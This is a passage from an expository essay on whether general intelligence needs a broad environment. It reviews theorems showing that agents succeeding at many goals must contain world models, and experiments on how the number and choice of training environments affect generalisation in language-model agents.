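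They add that a skill can look specialised without having evolved for its purpose. *Primary modules* are products of natural selection, such as a young cat's tendency to pounce on small moving objects. *Secondary modules* are skills that an individual learns slowly and practises until they become automatic, such as solving algebraic equations. Both kinds are fast and effortless, so an observer cannot tell from the finished skill whether a general learner produced it. People's specialised skills are therefore weaker evidence that the mind itself is specialised, since Carlsen's skill at chess is surely learned.

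In their reply, *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina (2017) object that Burkart and colleagues use "domain-general" in several ways that are not equivalent. It can mean that behaviour varies with circumstances, that the mind isn't divided into modules, that abilities depend on learning, that an animal reasons, or that it has something like beliefs. If flexible behaviour is enough, then sea-moss, a colony of tiny animals, is domain-general. Having something like beliefs is more demanding, because the animal must track a feature of its surroundings without being tied to one response, as octopuses seem to do.

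These properties also do not always occur together. Buskell and Halina cite studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows in which behavioural flexibility did not go together with innovation, problem-solving ability or brain size. So evidence that a broad world produces one kind of generality may not apply to the others. Jacobs and Gärdenfors (2017) also propose replacing the division between general and specific with a gradual scale.

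### Breadth as a list of skills

If every intelligence is specialised, a broad domain is just a collection of separate skills to learn. Training in ten sub-domains would give an agent ten skills but wouldn't help it learn an eleventh any faster. In the invented figures used earlier, each separate skill took 20 units of training, so the eleventh would also take 20. An agent that had learned a structure common to all the sub-domains would need only 5. On the specialist view, developers should add a sub-domain only when they want that particular skill, and should expect it to take up capacity that other skills could have used.

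Goldfeder and colleagues hold a qualified version of this view. They say that an agent must learn generic knowledge to specialise in a wide range of tasks, and they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, as language models do in pretraining. If that knowledge has to come from varied data, then breadth gives an agent more skills and also makes it quicker to learn new ones, which is what they want from an adaptable intelligence and what others call generality. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to show that an agent can get the same generic knowledge from a single domain.

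## What success over many goals requires inside an agent

Several researchers have tried to prove what generic knowledge an agent must have to succeed at many tasks. Their theorems deduce from an agent's performance what it must contain, which is usually a world model. Some apply to agents that succeed at many goals in one environment, and others to agents that succeed when the environment changes.

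### The Good Regulator Theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that controls an outcome despite disturbances. A thermostat, for example, adjusts a heater in response to the weather (the system), and the weather and the heater setting together determine the room's temperature (the outcome).

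Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible and behaves randomly only when necessary. They measure unpredictability by entropy. A room's temperature has an entropy of 0.88 bits if it is 19 degrees on 70% of days and 21 degrees on the rest, and zero if it is always 19 degrees.

Suppose a thermostat on frosty days sometimes picks a setting that gives 19 degrees and sometimes one that gives 21. It could lower the entropy by always aiming for the more common temperature, so the best thermostat produces only one temperature in each kind of weather. If two settings would both produce that temperature, a good thermostat has no need to choose between them at random and always picks the same one. The proof therefore shows that a good regulator's action depends only on the state of the system.

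The good regulator theorem proves much less than its paper's title claims. In a deep cellar where the weather makes no difference, a heater that never changes its setting is a good regulator, and so counts as a "model" of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system perfectly, so it never has to infer the system's state. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics.

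Wentworth first drops the assumption that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. If a regulator has only indirect evidence, such as frost on a window, the simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly like one that works out the probability of each state of the system and acts on those probabilities alone. But it need not calculate them, because a rule that goes straight from a frosted window to a heater setting could produce the same behaviour.

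### Preparing for an unknown game

To make the regulator form an estimate, Wentworth gives it information in two rounds. First, it sees some evidence about the system and decides what to remember. Then it learns which of many games it has to play, and acts using only its memory and the new information.

Suppose an agent studies the evening sky and concludes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 10%, 30%, 60% or 90%. In the morning somebody offers it a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. The agent should buy the ticket if the price is below its expected value.

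| Chance of rain | Price 20 | Price 50 | Price 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 30% | buy | refuse | refuse |
| 60% | buy | buy | refuse |
| 90% | buy | buy | buy |

If the price is always 50, the agent only has to remember "buy" or "refuse", which takes one bit. If the price could be 20, 50 or 80, each row of the table requires a different set of decisions, so the agent needs two bits to remember which of the four chances it found. If the price could be anything, it has to remember the exact chance. With tickets for snow and sunshine as well, it needs the probability of every kind of weather. This set of probabilities, given the evidence, is called the posterior.

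Wentworth proves that the agent's memory must correspond exactly to the posterior under four conditions. The agent makes optimal decisions, the information arrives in more than one round, memory is limited enough that the agent keeps as little as possible, and the games are varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different decisions in at least one game. If memory were unlimited, the agent could store a photograph of the sky instead of the posterior and work out the chance of rain later.

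The result is better evidence about why variety matters than about whether trained neural networks build internal models. An agent that plays a single game can discard most of what it saw, but one that plays a variety of games about the same weather has to keep everything relevant. One commenter took the result to show that, under plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complex tasks will build and use internal models, but trained networks are not optimal, and nothing ensures that they remember as little as possible.

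### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent be perfect and calculate how accurate its world model must be. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other.

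A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The failure rate $\delta$ measures regret. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a $\delta$ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

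The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. An outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The robot can press a green button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

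In ten pushes, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. A perfect robot therefore presses red when $k$ is 2 and green when $k$ is 3. The outsider raises $k$ from zero, notes where the robot switches, and gets an estimate of 3/10, which here is exactly right. An imperfect robot gives nearly the same information. It would press the wrong button when $k$ is 2 only if its failure rate were at least 38%, because it would be choosing a 38% chance over a 62% chance.

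Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since each push involves getting to the door and then seeing the required result, and the button adds one more sub-goal. With more pushes the estimate $\hat{P}$ becomes more precise. Its error is at most:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a door that opens half the time, this gives:

| Failure rate | Goal depth | Pushes | Largest possible error |
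|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 201 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 201 | 100 | 0.158 |
| 0.9 | 1,801 | 900 | 0.053 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. If it achieves even that rate on very long goals, it must know the door as well as the much more reliable agent in the second row does.

Knowledge of rare events is less certain. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the error at a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 can slightly exceed 0.01. An agent could therefore do well enough while treating the event as impossible.

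The outsider repeats the procedure for every state, action and outcome to build a complete model of the environment. At least for agents that pursue many long goals, this contradicts Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour is possible without internal models.

The theorem covers all goals up to a certain depth, but its proof uses only a small set of similar either-or tasks, like the one with the door. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could remove the need for theories that explain human-like cognition by special features of our ancestors' surroundings, such as a complex social life. Even a solitary animal would need a world model if it had to get such choices right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it. This weakens the case that only a rich world would favour world models, but it doesn't show that any animal faced such demanding choices.

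Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents with between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error of the extracted model fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, the agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

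### Why immediate goals and single goals are different

The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next step. If it wants the door open at once, it needs to know whether pushing works better than pulling, but not how often either works. Pushing is the right choice whether the chances are 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. The door task requires the actual probability because the agent must judge how many successes to expect over a series of attempts.

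An agent with a single long-term goal falls in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies policies that are optimal for one reward function, and notes that they don't contain full information about the environment. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, a fixed policy for one goal is a list of 20 choices, which can hold at most about 46 bits. The environment can have up to 500 non-zero transition probabilities, and the list is too short to record them all precisely. An agent that accepts many goals has a separate list for each goal.

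This supports a version of the claim that generality needs breadth, but the breadth is in the goals, which all concern the same 20 states. Suppose a chess player could reach any position you named, even an absurd one such as its own king surrounded by its own knights. It would need a thorough model of how chess positions change, but it might still be unable to play checkers. Even if general intelligence requires a world model, a model of one small world is not enough.

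### When the environment changes

An earlier theorem comes closer to the idea of several sub-domains. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with one objective must have learned a causal model if it performs well after many different changes to its environment. A causal model specifies what causes what, as well as what tends to occur together.

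Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment. Suppose that infections cause fevers, and that the treatment lowers fevers without curing infections. A normal temperature was a good sign in the old ward but means little in the new one, so a doctor who knew only that fevers and infections go together might send sick patients home. If fevers caused infections instead, the same treatment would make the patients safer. The old ward's records could look identical in both cases, so the doctor needs to know which causes which.

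The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must guess whether an unseen patient is infected and scores a point if correct. In an ordinary ward, a share $p$ of patients are infected. In another ward, a contaminated drip has also infected a random share $q$ of all patients, and the doctor knows this. The doctor should guess "infected" once $q + (1-q)p$ exceeds one half. If the doctor switches at a $q$ of 0.375, an observer can infer that $p$ is 0.2. By combining many such switches, the proof recovers the causal relations among all the variables that affect the score, including variables the doctor can't observe. If the doctor's guesses are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate, and the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

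An agent needs to know more to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue many goals in a fixed one. For example, an agent in a greenhouse where the air temperature and the thermometer reading always move together can plan for any goal without knowing which drives the other. If somebody then jams the thermometer at 20 degrees, the agent needs to know that the air temperature still affects the plants. Richens and colleagues make the same point formally. An environment's transition probabilities do not determine the causal relation between two things that change at the same time.

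Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how general competence arises from a narrow training objective. An agent that learned to sort patients by risk in every possible ward would also know enough to sort them by expected length of stay, provided it had modelled length of stay.

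Each of these changed environments, however, is a version of the same hospital with the value of one or more variables altered, so it is not a sub-domain in the full sense. Moving from a hospital to a courtroom brings in new variables, which Richens and Everitt say their method does not naturally represent. Their requirements are also very demanding, since the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable and every mixture of those changes. An agent that copes with fewer changes would probably need only part of the causal model.

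The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor only makes a diagnosis. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. It also points out that the earlier theorems assume the agent is given a label for its task or environment. An agent without such a label has to infer its task or environment from what has happened so far, so whatever it knows about the world has to be in its memory.

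### When the agent cannot see everything

The door theorem assumed an agent that sees the whole state and never acts randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chose between the green and red buttons by coin toss would always do at least half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the door that opens half the time, with a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error it allows rises from 0.105 to 0.189 at a depth of 51, and from 0.053 to 0.079 at a depth of 201.

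The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, and with no time limit it can't do better. It needs knowledge only for the first step, when it must choose the alternative that random wandering is more likely to satisfy. Cifuentes observes that the agent could achieve its goal without realising it, because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same would need no model.

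Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal needs only two alternatives, such as having the door open once or having it stay shut several times in a row. A door that opens 30% of the time has a 34.3% chance of staying shut three times in a row and a 24.0% chance of staying shut four times in a row. A perfect agent therefore prefers the door staying shut three times to it opening once, but prefers it opening once to it staying shut four times. These two choices show that $P$ lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. So quite a small variety of goals can force an agent to have a world model, as long as the goals require it to compare probabilities over several steps.

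### Blocks of tasks and changing regimes

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent needs to do well on average, even if it sometimes fails badly. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. It may act randomly and doesn't have to see the full state.

Suppose a delivery robot arrives at one of two identical-looking doors on different floors. The pharmacy is behind the door with 90% probability on one floor and 10% on the other. A robot that remembers its floor can win 90% of its bets on whether the pharmacy is there. A robot that forgets wins half on average across the two floors, a shortfall of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44%. A robot with a smaller shortfall must therefore remember something that distinguishes the floors. Nayebi proves this for any two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets.

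At even odds, a robot that gives the pharmacy a 70% chance of being there bets the same way as one that gives it 90%, so these bets don't reveal exactly how confident the robot is. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by varying the odds, much like varying the prices of the rain tickets. With ten evenly spaced odds and perfect bets, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

The result about blocks of tasks is the nearest of these theorems to a statement about sub-domains. Suppose the bets fall into separate blocks, such as finding rooms and predicting when lifts will arrive. In block $i$, let $q_i$ be the share of cases in which the robot's memory confuses two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Then:

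$$q_i \le \frac{2\bar{\delta}}{p_i\,c}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average shortfall over all blocks, $p_i$ is the share of bets that belong to block $i$, and $c$ depends on how confident the right bets are. For probabilities of 90% and 10%, $c$ is about 0.89. With an average shortfall of 2%, a block that makes up half of the bets can have confusion in at most 9% of cases. For a block that makes up 5% of the bets, the limit is a very loose 90%, so an agent can do well on average while knowing almost nothing about a small sub-domain.

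Nayebi calls the result "informational modularity". The theorem is only about what the memory distinguishes, so a single undivided memory that recorded everything would satisfy it. Despite the name, it does not require a mind made of separate parts, like the specialised mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby describe. The blocks don't have to require different abilities either, since the proof only requires that they have no bets in common.

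Another result concerns regimes, which are background conditions that change which bet is right. A rustle in the grass may signal danger only in the season when predators are about. If an animal can't tell the season from what it currently observes, it has to remember which season it is. Nayebi compares variables that persist in memory like this to basic components of emotion, because moods and bodily needs also last from one task to the next and influence how an animal handles each one. Nayebi says the comparison is about how an agent is organised and implies nothing about feelings.

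The comparison seems loose, because a robot that stores the words "winter timetable" also has a persistent variable that affects many tasks. The theorem doesn't require the variable to influence attention or learning, as emotions do. It also doesn't require the variable to be a drive, since knowing that predators are nearby doesn't give an agent anything to pursue.

The regime result bears on generality because mixing conditions that look alike but call for different actions makes an agent keep track of them. An agent that lives in only one season, or can always see which season it is, doesn't have to remember the season. Adding a second forest where predators are about in the same season would make the agent's world larger, but it wouldn't make the agent remember the season.

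All these requirements depend on what the bets or goals test. Nayebi proves that if two agents succeed at the same tests and keep no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match, apart from how they label things. But an agent doesn't have to represent a distinction that never affects its success. For example, an agent can't tell from a perfect model of what pushing and pulling do whether a door that opened when pushed would have opened if pulled instead. It could succeed at every goal in the theorems without being able to answer that question.

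### Whether containing a model means much

One could object that almost anything contains a model if an observer interprets it generously enough. For example, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent keeps itself or its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment and updating them consistently.

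The theorem applies even to a doorstop, since an observer can say that it always believes the door is open. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call such a model trivial because the doorstop has only one internal state. A detective, by contrast, eliminates suspects as evidence comes in, so the beliefs an observer attributes to the detective change in an informative way. Many agents lie between these two cases. Virgo and colleagues hold that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent and what its goal is.

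The theorem about goals is harder to dismiss in this way. A doorstop can't choose correctly between the green and red buttons for every value of $k$. Richens and colleagues also compare the extracted model with the real environment, so the observer can't simply invent one. They contrast this with older theorems that attribute beliefs to an agent because its choices are consistent. Those theorems can assign a model to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing.

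The theorem also applies to the huge lookup table that Russell and Norvig imagined, which could list the right first action for every composite goal. The table would contain a world model, because an outsider could work out the door's probability from its entries, yet it never predicts or plans. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it. This may matter less for agents that people build, since a compact model would give the same answers using much less memory, but the theorem doesn't take memory into account.

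To find out whether an agent uses its model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike those in its training. The network was therefore using the representation to make its predictions. It learned to do this in a very narrow world, so at least this much internal structure doesn't require a broad one.

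### What the theorems imply about training

The theorems describe agents that are already competent. The proof with the door uses only the agent's first action, so the agent must have its knowledge before it acts. An agent that needed twenty pushes to understand the door would fail. The theorem therefore fits definitions of general intelligence that require existing ability better than definitions based on learning, such as Chollet's.

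The theorem has limited application to the real world, which may be too complicated for any agent to model fully in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent can't learn a good enough model beforehand, nobody can guarantee that it will achieve goals that take many steps, so it will have to keep learning as it acts. If so, a general agent in a broad world may depend more on how it learns than on how complete its initial model is.

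The causal theorem implies that if an agent learned to cope with changed wards from data alone, the data must have contained enough information to work out what causes what. Without further assumptions, records from a ward where nothing changes are not enough, however many patients they cover. Richens and Everitt therefore warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't ensure that the agent can learn one.

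The missing information could come from built-in assumptions or from data collected under changed conditions. In the fever example, even unlabelled temperature readings from a ward with a different infection rate could in principle help. A second ward with the same patients, treatments and routines would add nothing, but a single ward could be enough if the agent saw what happened after each kind of treatment.

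## Whether more and richer training environments produce generalisation

A learner may memorise answers even if its training data are enough to reveal a general rule. Whether it memorises or learns the rule depends partly on how many different tasks it practises.

### When a rule becomes cheaper than memorising

Suppose a learner sees what a one-kilo bag of apples cost at a market stall and has to predict the cost of the next one. Each stall has its own price per kilo, and the scales are slightly inaccurate. In training there are only two stalls, which charge 1 and 3 a kilo. If the first bag cost 2.80, the learner could predict 2.80 again, or it could recognise the stall that charges 3 and predict 3. Recognising the stall works better in training because it removes the error from the scales. But at a new stall that charges 2.20, a learner using this method would still predict 3, whereas repeating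 the first bag's cost would give a prediction close to 2.20.

Now suppose training includes a thousand stalls, with prices spread evenly between 1 and 3. The learner would have to store a thousand prices, and the list would hardly help, since about 200 of them lie within 0.20 of the price it saw. Repeating the observed price is then almost as accurate and needs no list.

Raventós and colleagues (2023) observed a switch like this in small transformers. Each problem consisted of example pairs of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next number. When training included only a few rules, the network treated every new problem as if it followed one of them. Once the number of rules passed a certain threshold, the network solved new problems about as well as a standard statistical method that stores no list of rules.

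In 2020 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar result with Procgen, their set of video games whose levels a program generates at random. Agents trained on few levels of a game did well on those levels and much worse on new ones, and the gap shrank as the number of training levels grew.

Both results are about in-domain generalisation. All the levels of a game have the same rules, just as all the stalls sell apples by weight. Visiting more stalls teaches a learner nothing about bus timetables. We need separate evidence to know whether training in varied environments helps an agent in an environment with different rules.

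### More environments for the same amount of training

To find out whether extra environments help, researchers have to keep the amount of training fixed, because extra practice of any kind might help. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models. They built 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one type and checks the answers. The problem types include sorting numbers into ascending order, completing a Sudoku grid, and finding a route through a network that visits every point once. The model has to reason out the answer in words, without running code.

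Researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each collection contained all the smaller ones, and the training was otherwise identical. Every model did better in the 50 unseen environments after training on a larger collection. The amount of data can't explain this, because a single environment can generate any number of problems.

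This is fairly good evidence that adding environments helps, but there was only one collection of each size, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were included. A collection of 256 is also more likely than a collection of four to contain an environment that closely resembles any given test environment.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 environments together. The model had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of processor time on other reasoning problems. The new training raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training instead added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing.

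Some of the 3.37-point difference probably came from better-chosen difficulty rather than from the number of environments. The original training was already varied, with about 136,000 problems from several fields, but the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model. Each began with its easiest problems and moved up a level once the model solved 90% of those at its current level, so the model spent fewer attempts on problems it always solved or always failed. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty, the results were consistently worse than with adjustable difficulty.

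Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, fixed the number of problems instead. One model practised 20,000 problems of a single type, in which it had to write a program that fitted some examples. Another practised 5,000 problems of that type and 5,000 of each of three more types. For a program that sorts lists, the extra problems might be:

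- to predict what the program returns for 3, 1, 2;
- to find a list for which it returns 1, 2, 3;
- to find a list that makes it fail a test.

The model with mixed practice did clearly better in mathematics, which neither model practised in this training. In programming, it solved slightly fewer problems on a single attempt but more when it had ten attempts. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance improved little by comparison and still levelled off early.

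Although all four types of problem are about the same subject, computer programs, the mixture required a broader range of abilities. Predicting an output requires working forwards through a program, and finding an input requires working backwards.

### When more environments make an agent worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, got a very different result with a pool of 200 environments that the agent sees as images. In one, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. In another it plays poker, and in a third it slides cars around a crowded car park to let one out.

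The first experiment used 7,680 training samples in total, so each of 20 environments got 384 samples but each of 160 got only 48. Performance rose and fell irregularly as the number of environments increased. Too little practice in each environment could explain this, so a second experiment used 256 samples for every environment. Success in 30 held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the larger run used more than two and a half times as much data. Success also fell in the 20 environments that all the models had practised, from 66.3% with 40 training environments to 42.1% with 160.

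The images seem to be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues made two versions of each of six environments, one with images and one that described the same scene in text. For each version, they trained six specialists, each on one environment, and one model on a mixture of all six. The table gives average success rates.

| Version | Before training | Six specialists | One mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
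| Text | 46.5% | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| Images | 22.1% | 48.4% | 43.2% |

The mixed model scored below the specialists' average, by 1.3% with text and 10.7% with images in relative terms. Even with images, training on the mixture nearly doubled the model's score. If every model got the same total number of samples, as in the other runs, the mixed model had only a sixth as much practice in each environment as the specialist did. That would have favoured the specialists, but it would have applied equally to the text version, where the gap was much smaller.

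Counting environments can be misleading, as the results for individual environments show. One of the six was about rotating a grid of numbers and another about reading a grid in a spiral. With images, practice at rotating raised success at spirals from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than practice at spirals did, so these two environments behave almost like one. But practice at questions about noughts and crosses lowered success at rotating from 25.0% to 22.1%, a small case of negative transfer.

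Gradient conflict is one cause of this sort of interference. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which lists how much to raise or lower each parameter of the network. Suppose a network has only two parameters. Changing them by +3 and +1 would make it better at a maze, and changing them by −2 and +2 would make it better at a card game. If it trains on both, it makes the average change, +0.5 and +1.5. For small steps, it then improves at the maze at only 30% of the rate it would if it trained on the maze alone, and at the card game at 25% of the rate it would if it trained on the card game alone. Without conflict, each skill would improve at half its usual rate, because it gets half the training.

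Researchers measure the conflict by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_1|\,|g_2|} = \frac{(3)(-2) + (1)(2)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{8}} \approx -0.45$$

A value of 1 means that both environments call for the same change, 0 that the changes are unrelated, and −1 that they are exactly opposite. Zhu and colleagues found several strongly negative values among the image versions and milder ones among the text versions, although the puzzles had the same rules. The conflict may therefore come from learning to read the pictures. Misreading them was also one of the two main causes they found for the model's mistakes.

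This could partly explain why their results differ from RLVE's, where every problem was in text and adding environments kept helping. RLVE's adjustable difficulty may also have helped. Still, having many environments doesn't guarantee generality, since the agent learned less from 160 environments than from 60.

### Choosing environments by the abilities they require

If the number of environments is a poor guide, developers need another way to choose them. Zhu and colleagues first recorded 40 attempts at each environment, half by a small model and half by a stronger one. They then had GPT-5 break each attempt into small abilities, such as identifying the target's position, and merge those that differed only in wording. This gave 72 core abilities across the 200 environments.

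A program then built up a training set one environment at a time, at each step adding the environment with the largest gain:

$$\text{Gain} = \text{new coverage} - \text{redundancy} - \text{conflict}$$

New coverage is the total weight of the abilities that no chosen environment requires yet. Redundancy is the candidate's similarity to the chosen environment most like it, and conflict is the size of its most negative gradient cosine with any chosen environment. Suppose one candidate adds abilities with a total weight of 2, has a redundancy of 0.9 and has a conflict of 0.5. Its gain is 2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.6. Another adds abilities with a total weight of 1, has a redundancy of 0.2 and has no conflict, so its gain is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The program picks the second candidate even though it adds less coverage. The program needed 30 environments to cover all 72 abilities.

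The next table compares this set with alternatives in the 30 held-out environments. Every trained model was trained on the same total number of samples. In single-turn environments the agent answers once, and in multi-turn environments it acts step by step.

| Training environments | Single-turn success | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 drawn evenly from human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
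| 30 with very different descriptions | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| 30 with very different program code | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on three of the five sets made the agent worse at multi-turn tasks. The set chosen by ability produced the best results, and it still did better than training on all 170 environments with 256 samples each, which used nearly six times as much data.

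However, covering the abilities was not enough by itself. When Zhu and colleagues left out the penalty for conflict, the program chose 34 environments. These presumably covered all 72 abilities, since the program stops only when it has covered every one, but they scored 18.5 and 6.8, hardly different from the set drawn from human-made categories. An agent apparently also needs environments that it can learn together.

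One reason for caution about the method is that the list of 72 abilities came from all 200 environments, including the 30 held out for testing, so the selection used some information from the test environments. Another is that the scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which training on 60 environments chosen without this method gave a score of 36.4% in the same held-out environments. The earlier run used twice as much training data, but the difference in scores is so large that it is unclear whether selecting environments by ability works better than using a well-sized collection chosen without the method.

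How training progresses through a collection of environments also matters. Zhu and colleagues first gave the model text descriptions of the images, then gradually withdrew them while making the puzzles larger. With the same 30 environments, this raised the multi-turn score from 12.2 to 16.8, while RLVE's method of adjusting difficulty raised it to 13.7.

### What makes one environment teach more than another

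Developers who can train a model in only one or two environments would like to know in advance which ones will lead to the best generalisation. Liu and colleagues at Meta looked for signs that could help developers choose. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were Sokoban, SciWorld (a laboratory), WebShop (an online store) and ALFWorld (a household).

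They estimated how much information a state contains by counting its characters, and how much planning a task takes by averaging the number of steps, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50. The table gives these measurements and the success rates in environments left out of each training run.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
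| Starting model | – | – | 38.3% | 21.9% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 35.8% | 19.8% | 12.0% | – |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 34.0% | 20.0% | – | 13.0% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 30.5% | – | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All twelve results are worse than the starting model's in the same environment. None of the training made the agent more general, so the comparison only shows which training reduced performance least in other environments.

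Training in SciWorld or Sokoban did the least damage overall. Both have long states and long tasks, whereas WebShop has short tasks and ALFWorld has short states. More realistic training environments didn't always give better results. ALFWorld's household is much more like SciWorld's laboratory than Sokoban's grid is, yet success in SciWorld was 13.0% after training in Sokoban and only 10.0% after training in ALFWorld.

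That comparison is fragile. Household training had raised the agent's score in the household by 60.6 points, while Sokoban training had raised its score in Sokoban by only 35.7, so the agent may have changed less in Sokoban. Liu and colleagues checked this by training in Sokoban for twice as long, which brought the gain there to 68.4 points. Success in the laboratory then fell to 9.7%, about the same as after household training. Success in the online store was 36.9%, well above the 30.5% after household training. Sokoban therefore still looks like the better training environment overall, but no longer for the laboratory.

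Counting characters is also a crude way to measure information. Sokoban has the longest states of the four environments even though its puzzle has only one box. This is probably because Liu and colleagues spelled out the coordinates of the walls and objects, after finding that the model hardly improved when it saw the grid as a matrix. With only four environments to rank, it is also fairly easy to find two features that fit the ranking. Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" and say that it may not isolate the factors that matter.

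They therefore tried changing one of the features directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as a blue wall or a monitor showing a page from the online store. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Compared with the same training without the details, total success in the other three environments was 7.0% higher after household training, 5.7% higher after Sokoban and 33.4% higher after WebShop. After WebShop training, success in the household was 25.8% with the added details and 17.0% without them. The starting model's success rate there was 21.9%, so WebShop training improved household performance only when the details were added.

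This is better evidence than the ranking because only one thing changed. But the only new skill a blue wall requires is ignoring it. The agent may have learned to look for what matters, which is useful almost anywhere, instead of relying on the exact wording of a familiar environment. If so, the benefit comes from having to pick out what is relevant, and a longer state full of relevant facts might not have the same effect.

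Whether the agent reasoned before acting made an even bigger difference. After household training, an agent that reasoned step by step before each action succeeded in 30.5% of its attempts in the online store. One that learned to act without reasoning succeeded in only 1.0%, though its household score had risen by 51.3 points. Both agents trained in the same environment, so this fits the view that generality depends largely on the learner.

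Liu and colleagues also found that earlier training protected only the skills it covered. Their starting model had been trained on examples from every environment except Sokoban. Further training in WebShop cut its success in the household environment by 22%, compared with 58% for a model that hadn't been trained on the examples. But the WebShop training also cut the first model's success in Sokoban by 36%, while the other model's rose slightly.

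### The same pair of environments with opposite results

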